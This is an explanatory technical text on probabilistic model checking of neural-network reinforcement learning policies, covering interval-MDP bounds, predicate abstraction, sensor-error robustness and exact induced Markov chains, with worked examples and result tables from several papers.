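A trained neural network is a single fixed policy, so a verifier who has its weights in principle has to analyse only one Markov chain. But many networks take positions and speeds as input, and these vary continuously, which gives the chain infinitely many states. The verifier can instead compute bounds on what the network does and find the worst case over every policy within them.

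Testing the network is easier but can miss rare failures. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents to steer around obstacles and picked the five best. None collided in 100 random trials, yet verification software found inputs on which each of them acts unsafely. An agent may almost never encounter such an input, so the verifier still has to calculate the probability of disaster.

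### From a network to an interval model

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) calculates an upper bound on this probability for networks that choose actions at random. It assumes a known environment in which each action has one definite result, so all the randomness comes from the network. The method has four steps.

1. Group the states into regions, such as "10 to 12 metres from the car ahead, at 28 to 29 metres per second".
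2. Bound the probability of each action over all the states in a region.
3. Build an interval MDP whose states are the regions and whose probability intervals are these bounds.
4. Compute the highest probability of reaching a failure state within k steps.

For step 2, the network has to be written as a mixed-integer linear program. Each hidden unit in these networks outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so one binary variable per unit can record which case applies. A solver then finds the lowest and highest raw score, l_a and u_a, that the network gives each action a anywhere in the region. The network turns scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. The probability of a is therefore at most

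exp(u_a) / (exp(u_a) + Σ_{b≠a} exp(l_b)).

If the score for "go" lies between 1 and 2 and the score for "stop" between 0 and 0.5, the probability of "go" is at most 0.881, which is its value when "go" scores 2 and "stop" scores 0. Swapping the upper and lower scores gives the lower bound, 0.622. The formula printed in the paper has 1 − l_b in place of l_b and would give an upper bound of 0.731 here, which is too low if some state has scores of 2 and 0. Even the correct bounds can be loose, because the extreme scores of different actions may occur at different states.

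In step 3, the program splits each region R into parts R_1, …, R_m and bounds the action probabilities separately in each part. For each part and action, it also computes a region next(R_j, a) that contains every state the action can lead to. A region counts as failed if any state in it is a failure. For all other regions, the worst case within n steps is

V_n(R) = max_j max_p Σ_a p(a) · V_{n−1}(next(R_j, a)),

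where p ranges over the distributions that respect the bounds for part R_j, and V_0 is 0.

This value is never below the network's true risk. Suppose the real run is in some state of R. The imaginary player who maximises the risk can pick the part that contains this state and give each action the same probability as the real network does. These probabilities respect the bounds and add up to 1. Whichever action follows, the real next state lies in next(R_j, a), so the same argument applies with one fewer step. The theorem is correct, but the published proof gives every action its upper bound at once, which is not a valid choice because the total can exceed 1.

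### Coarse and fine regions

The bound can be far too high, because the player may combine choices that the network never makes on the same run. Suppose a robot approaches a closed door. "Go" moves it from the far region to the near region, and from the near region into the door. "Stop" ends the run safely in either region. The robot's sideways position x, between 0 and 1, stays the same throughout the run. The network chooses "go" with probability 0.2 + 0.4x in the far region and 0.3 − 0.25x in the near region.

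If the verifier does not split the regions, the probability of "go" is at most 0.6 in the far region and 0.3 in the near region, so the bound is 0.6 · 0.3 = 0.18. But the network reaches 0.6 only at x = 1 and 0.3 only at x = 0. The true risk at x is (0.2 + 0.4x)(0.3 − 0.25x), which peaks at about 0.072 when x = 0.35. Splitting both regions into equal strips of x brings the bound closer to this value.

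| Strips per region | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.095 |
| 8 | 0.083 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the verifier needs four strips to show that the network is safe. Like the statewise closure of a linked set, the bound is conservative because it loses the link, and splitting into strips restores part of it.

Splitting takes much more computation when there are many variables, since halving a region along each of six variables produces 64 parts. Bacci and Parker therefore split only where the network's behaviour varies a lot. They set a limit on the *spread*, the difference between the upper and lower bounds on an action's probability, and keep splitting a region until every action's spread is within the limit. To save time, the program first samples 1,000 states from the region. If the sampled probabilities already differ by more than the limit, it splits the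 region without calling the solver. It also uses the samples to choose where to cut, so that states with similar probabilities stay together.

### Results from 2022

Bacci and Parker tested the method on networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. The three tasks were to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it with a paddle, to avoid running into a car ahead that drives at a constant speed, and to keep a pole balanced upright. The regions were rectangles, octagons (which can also have diagonal edges) or more general polyhedra. To keep the model small, the program could replace a new region with a larger one it had already visited.

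| Task | Steps | Shape | Spread limit | Reuses larger regions | Bound on the risk | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| ball | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| ball | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 |
| car | 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| car | 7 | octagons | 0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| car | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
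| pole | 6 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

For the car, the bound fell from 0.62 to 0.031 when the verifier used better regions. Both are valid upper bounds, so at least 95% of the first was slack. Polyhedra fitted to the network's decision boundaries are more flexible than rectangles and divided one sample region into 25 parts instead of 450, but they often gave worse final bounds for the car.

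The runs were short because the program typically could not check longer ones within three hours. It spent most of that time building the interval model.

Networks that always choose the same action in a given state need no probability intervals. Bacci and Parker's earlier *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) splits regions until the network takes a single action throughout each part. The only randomness comes from faults, such as an action that fails to execute, so the resulting model is an ordinary MDP. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) also uses an ordinary MDP, for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, and model checking exposed an easily overlooked error in how that network had been produced.

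### Policy predicate abstraction

*Policy predicate abstraction* groups states into one abstract state when they satisfy the same predicates, which are true-or-false conditions such as x + y ≤ 1. The abstract model allows an action in an abstract state if the network chooses it in at least one of the grouped states, so it represents the network as a multi-strategy over abstract states.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends this method to actions with random outcomes. The extended method assumes the worst about any choices by the environment that have no known probabilities. Unlike Bacci and Parker's method, it places no limit on the number of steps. However, the network must always pick the same action in a given state, and the state variables must be whole numbers within fixed ranges.

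The algorithm starts with a single predicate, which separates unsafe states from the rest, and computes the worst case in the abstract model. If this is within the safety threshold, the network is safe. Otherwise, the algorithm collects the most probable abstract paths to an unsafe state until their total probability exceeds the threshold, and checks whether the real system could produce them. The check can fail for several reasons:

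- The environment does not allow one of the paths.
- The environment allows the path, but the network would choose a different action along the way.
- Each path is possible, but no single starting state makes enough of them possible together.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the algorithm finds two unsafe paths, each with probability 0.15, for a total of 0.3. If one path can start only at x = 1 and the other only at x = 3, the real risk from these paths is 0.15. The algorithm then adds the predicate "x is at most 1", which separates the two starting states, and tries again. Each failed check makes the grouping finer, and there are finitely many states, so the algorithm must eventually stop. Vinzent and colleagues prove that its answer is then correct.

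The algorithm can also compute lower and upper bounds on the network's risk by moving the threshold up and down. Vinzent and colleagues tested this on 32 combinations of planning task and network, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. The networks had two hidden layers. In the block-stacking tasks, blocks sometimes fall, and a state with too many blocks on the table is unsafe. In the transport task, a truck may drop a package if it carries more than one.

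| Task | Units per hidden layer | Bounds on the risk | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 |
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 31,376 |
| transport | 32 | 0.1 to 1 | not finished |

The algorithm finished in 16 of the 32 cases. In ten of these, it proved that the risk from the worst starting state was at least 0.95. In the other six, it determined the risk to within 0.05. The lowest upper bound in any case was 0.19, so none of the networks would have passed at a threshold of 0.1. In all the transport cases, the upper bound stayed at 1 until the program ran out of time or memory.

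General-purpose model checkers did much worse. Vinzent and colleagues translated the networks into the input languages of five such tools, including Storm and PRISM. Only one tool, Storm, solved a case. It took 180 seconds, and the new algorithm solved the same case in less than 80.

### When the agent's observations are unreliable

A verifier may know exactly what the network does with each input but not which input it will receive. Suppose a sensor can be slightly wrong, and let N(s) be the set of observations the agent might get in state s. If the network π always takes the same action on the same observation, the actions it might take in s are

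θ(s) = {π(o) : o ∈ N(s)}.

For a deterministic network, the bound is a set of permitted actions for each state. These sets form a deterministic multi-strategy, so the verifier can delete all other actions and solve the restricted MDP. If the network randomises, the bound is instead a set of distributions over actions for each state.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool, built on top of Storm, that supports this kind of analysis. One example is a taxi that must not run out of fuel, in a model with 8,576 states. With an exact fuel gauge, the trained network never runs out and always completes two jobs. To model a car without a precise gauge, the tool groups fuel levels such as 8, 9 and 10, and at each level permits every action the network would take at any of the three. It then computes the best and worst cases, which moved closer together as the group got smaller.

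The worst case over θ is exact if the error in each state can take any value in its range, regardless of the errors in other states. For an agent without memory, the worst case is the same whether the error is fixed or changes over time, because at least one of the worst compliant policies is memoryless.

The worst case over θ can be higher than the true worst case if errors in different states are linked. Suppose the agent in the two-step example reads a gauge that should show 3 in the first state and 6 in the second. The network takes the risky action at readings of 4 and 5 and is careful otherwise. If each reading can be off by 1 independently, the agent may see 4 and then 5, take both risks and reach the bad state with probability 0.271. But if the gauge is off by 1 in the same direction in both states, it shows either 4 and 7 or 2 and 5. The agent then takes only one risk, and the true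 worst case is 0.19. At the threshold of 0.2, treating the errors as independent would reject a safe agent.

Memory can create a link even within one state. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) considers sensors whose error probabilities are uncertain. In its *sticky* model, these probabilities depend only on the true state and the action, while in its *non-sticky* model they can also depend on the history, and therefore on what the agent remembers.

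One of their examples is a rover that measures the size and texture of sand before deciding whether to cross it. The rover can cross large, smooth sand or small, angular sand, but gets stuck in the other two kinds. Suppose the sand is large and angular, and each measurement is wrong with probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The rover gets stuck if exactly one measurement is wrong. In the sticky model, the texture error must have the same probability whether the size measurement is right or wrong, and the highest risk of getting stuck is 0.7 · 0.3 + 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.42. In the non-sticky model, the texture error can have probability 0.3 after a correct size measurement and 0.1 after a wrong one, which raises the highest risk to 0.7 · 0.3 + 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.48.

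The non-sticky model always gives a conservative bound for the sticky one, and it is much easier to solve. Kraske and colleagues look for the largest error at which a given policy still performs well enough. Their algorithm takes polynomial time for the non-sticky model and up to exponential time for the sticky one. It handles problems with tens of thousands of states if the agent's memory is finite.

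With continuous sensor readings, computing θ(s) is difficult. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares methods for finding all the inputs on which a network acts unsafely. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method, PREMAP, covered 90.8% of the unsafe inputs in 12.8 seconds, and a sampling method, RF-ProVe, covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. Incomplete searches like these are useful for finding faults, but a verifier who used one to build θ could leave out a dangerous action and overestimate safety.

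### Checking the network exactly

If the agent can reach only finitely many states and the program can list them, the network does not need to be bounded. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start from the initial state, query the network for its action probabilities, add every state that these actions can lead to, and repeat for each new state. This builds the exact induced Markov chain, which Storm then solves. The method treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks of any size, but the network's action probabilities must depend only on the current state.

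They compared the result with two simpler calculations. One assumes that the network always takes its most probable action. The other finds the maximum over all policies without using the network.

| Game and event | States in exact chain | Most probable action only | Exact | Maximum over all policies | Seconds for exact result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*: crossing the road safely | 496 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 11 |
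| *Crazy Climber*: collision | 40,960 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,313 |
| obstacle avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 15,625 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 | 1,325 |

In *Crazy Climber*, the most probable actions never cause a collision, but the real agent sometimes takes less probable ones and will eventually collide with probability 1. In the obstacle task, the maximum risk over all policies overestimates the network's true risk, which is 0.84.

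In all three games, the exact chain has as many states as the full MDP. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so a network that uses it can reach every state that any policy can reach. A network that always picks the same action may reach far fewer, such as 123 instead of 496 in *Freeway*.

The number of states eventually limits the method. On a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, Gross and colleagues checked a network that avoids obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The full MDP had about 119 million transitions, too many for Storm. The network's chain had 29 million and took 52 minutes to build and under four to solve. On a 12 × 12 grid, the chain had almost three million states and the check failed. Medical models can be much smaller. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) studies a model with hundreds of states, small enough to check every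 possible treatment policy.

The black-box approach also suits language models. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for models that choose each action from the current state alone. According to Marzari and colleagues, methods that analyze a network's internal calculations work less well on these models because their *attention* mechanism, which combines information from different parts of the input, lacks the simple piecewise-linear form that the methods assume.

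Exact checking is infeasible for an agent that reads its whole transcript during a long task, because there are too many possible transcripts to list. Networks with an internal memory pose a similar problem, since bounds on everything the memory might contain are often too loose to show whether the agent is safe. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) instead samples the memory contents that actually occur when the trained policy runs, then estimates how often the network misbehaves, with a statistical bound on the error. This scales better, but without the certainty of a worst-case bound.
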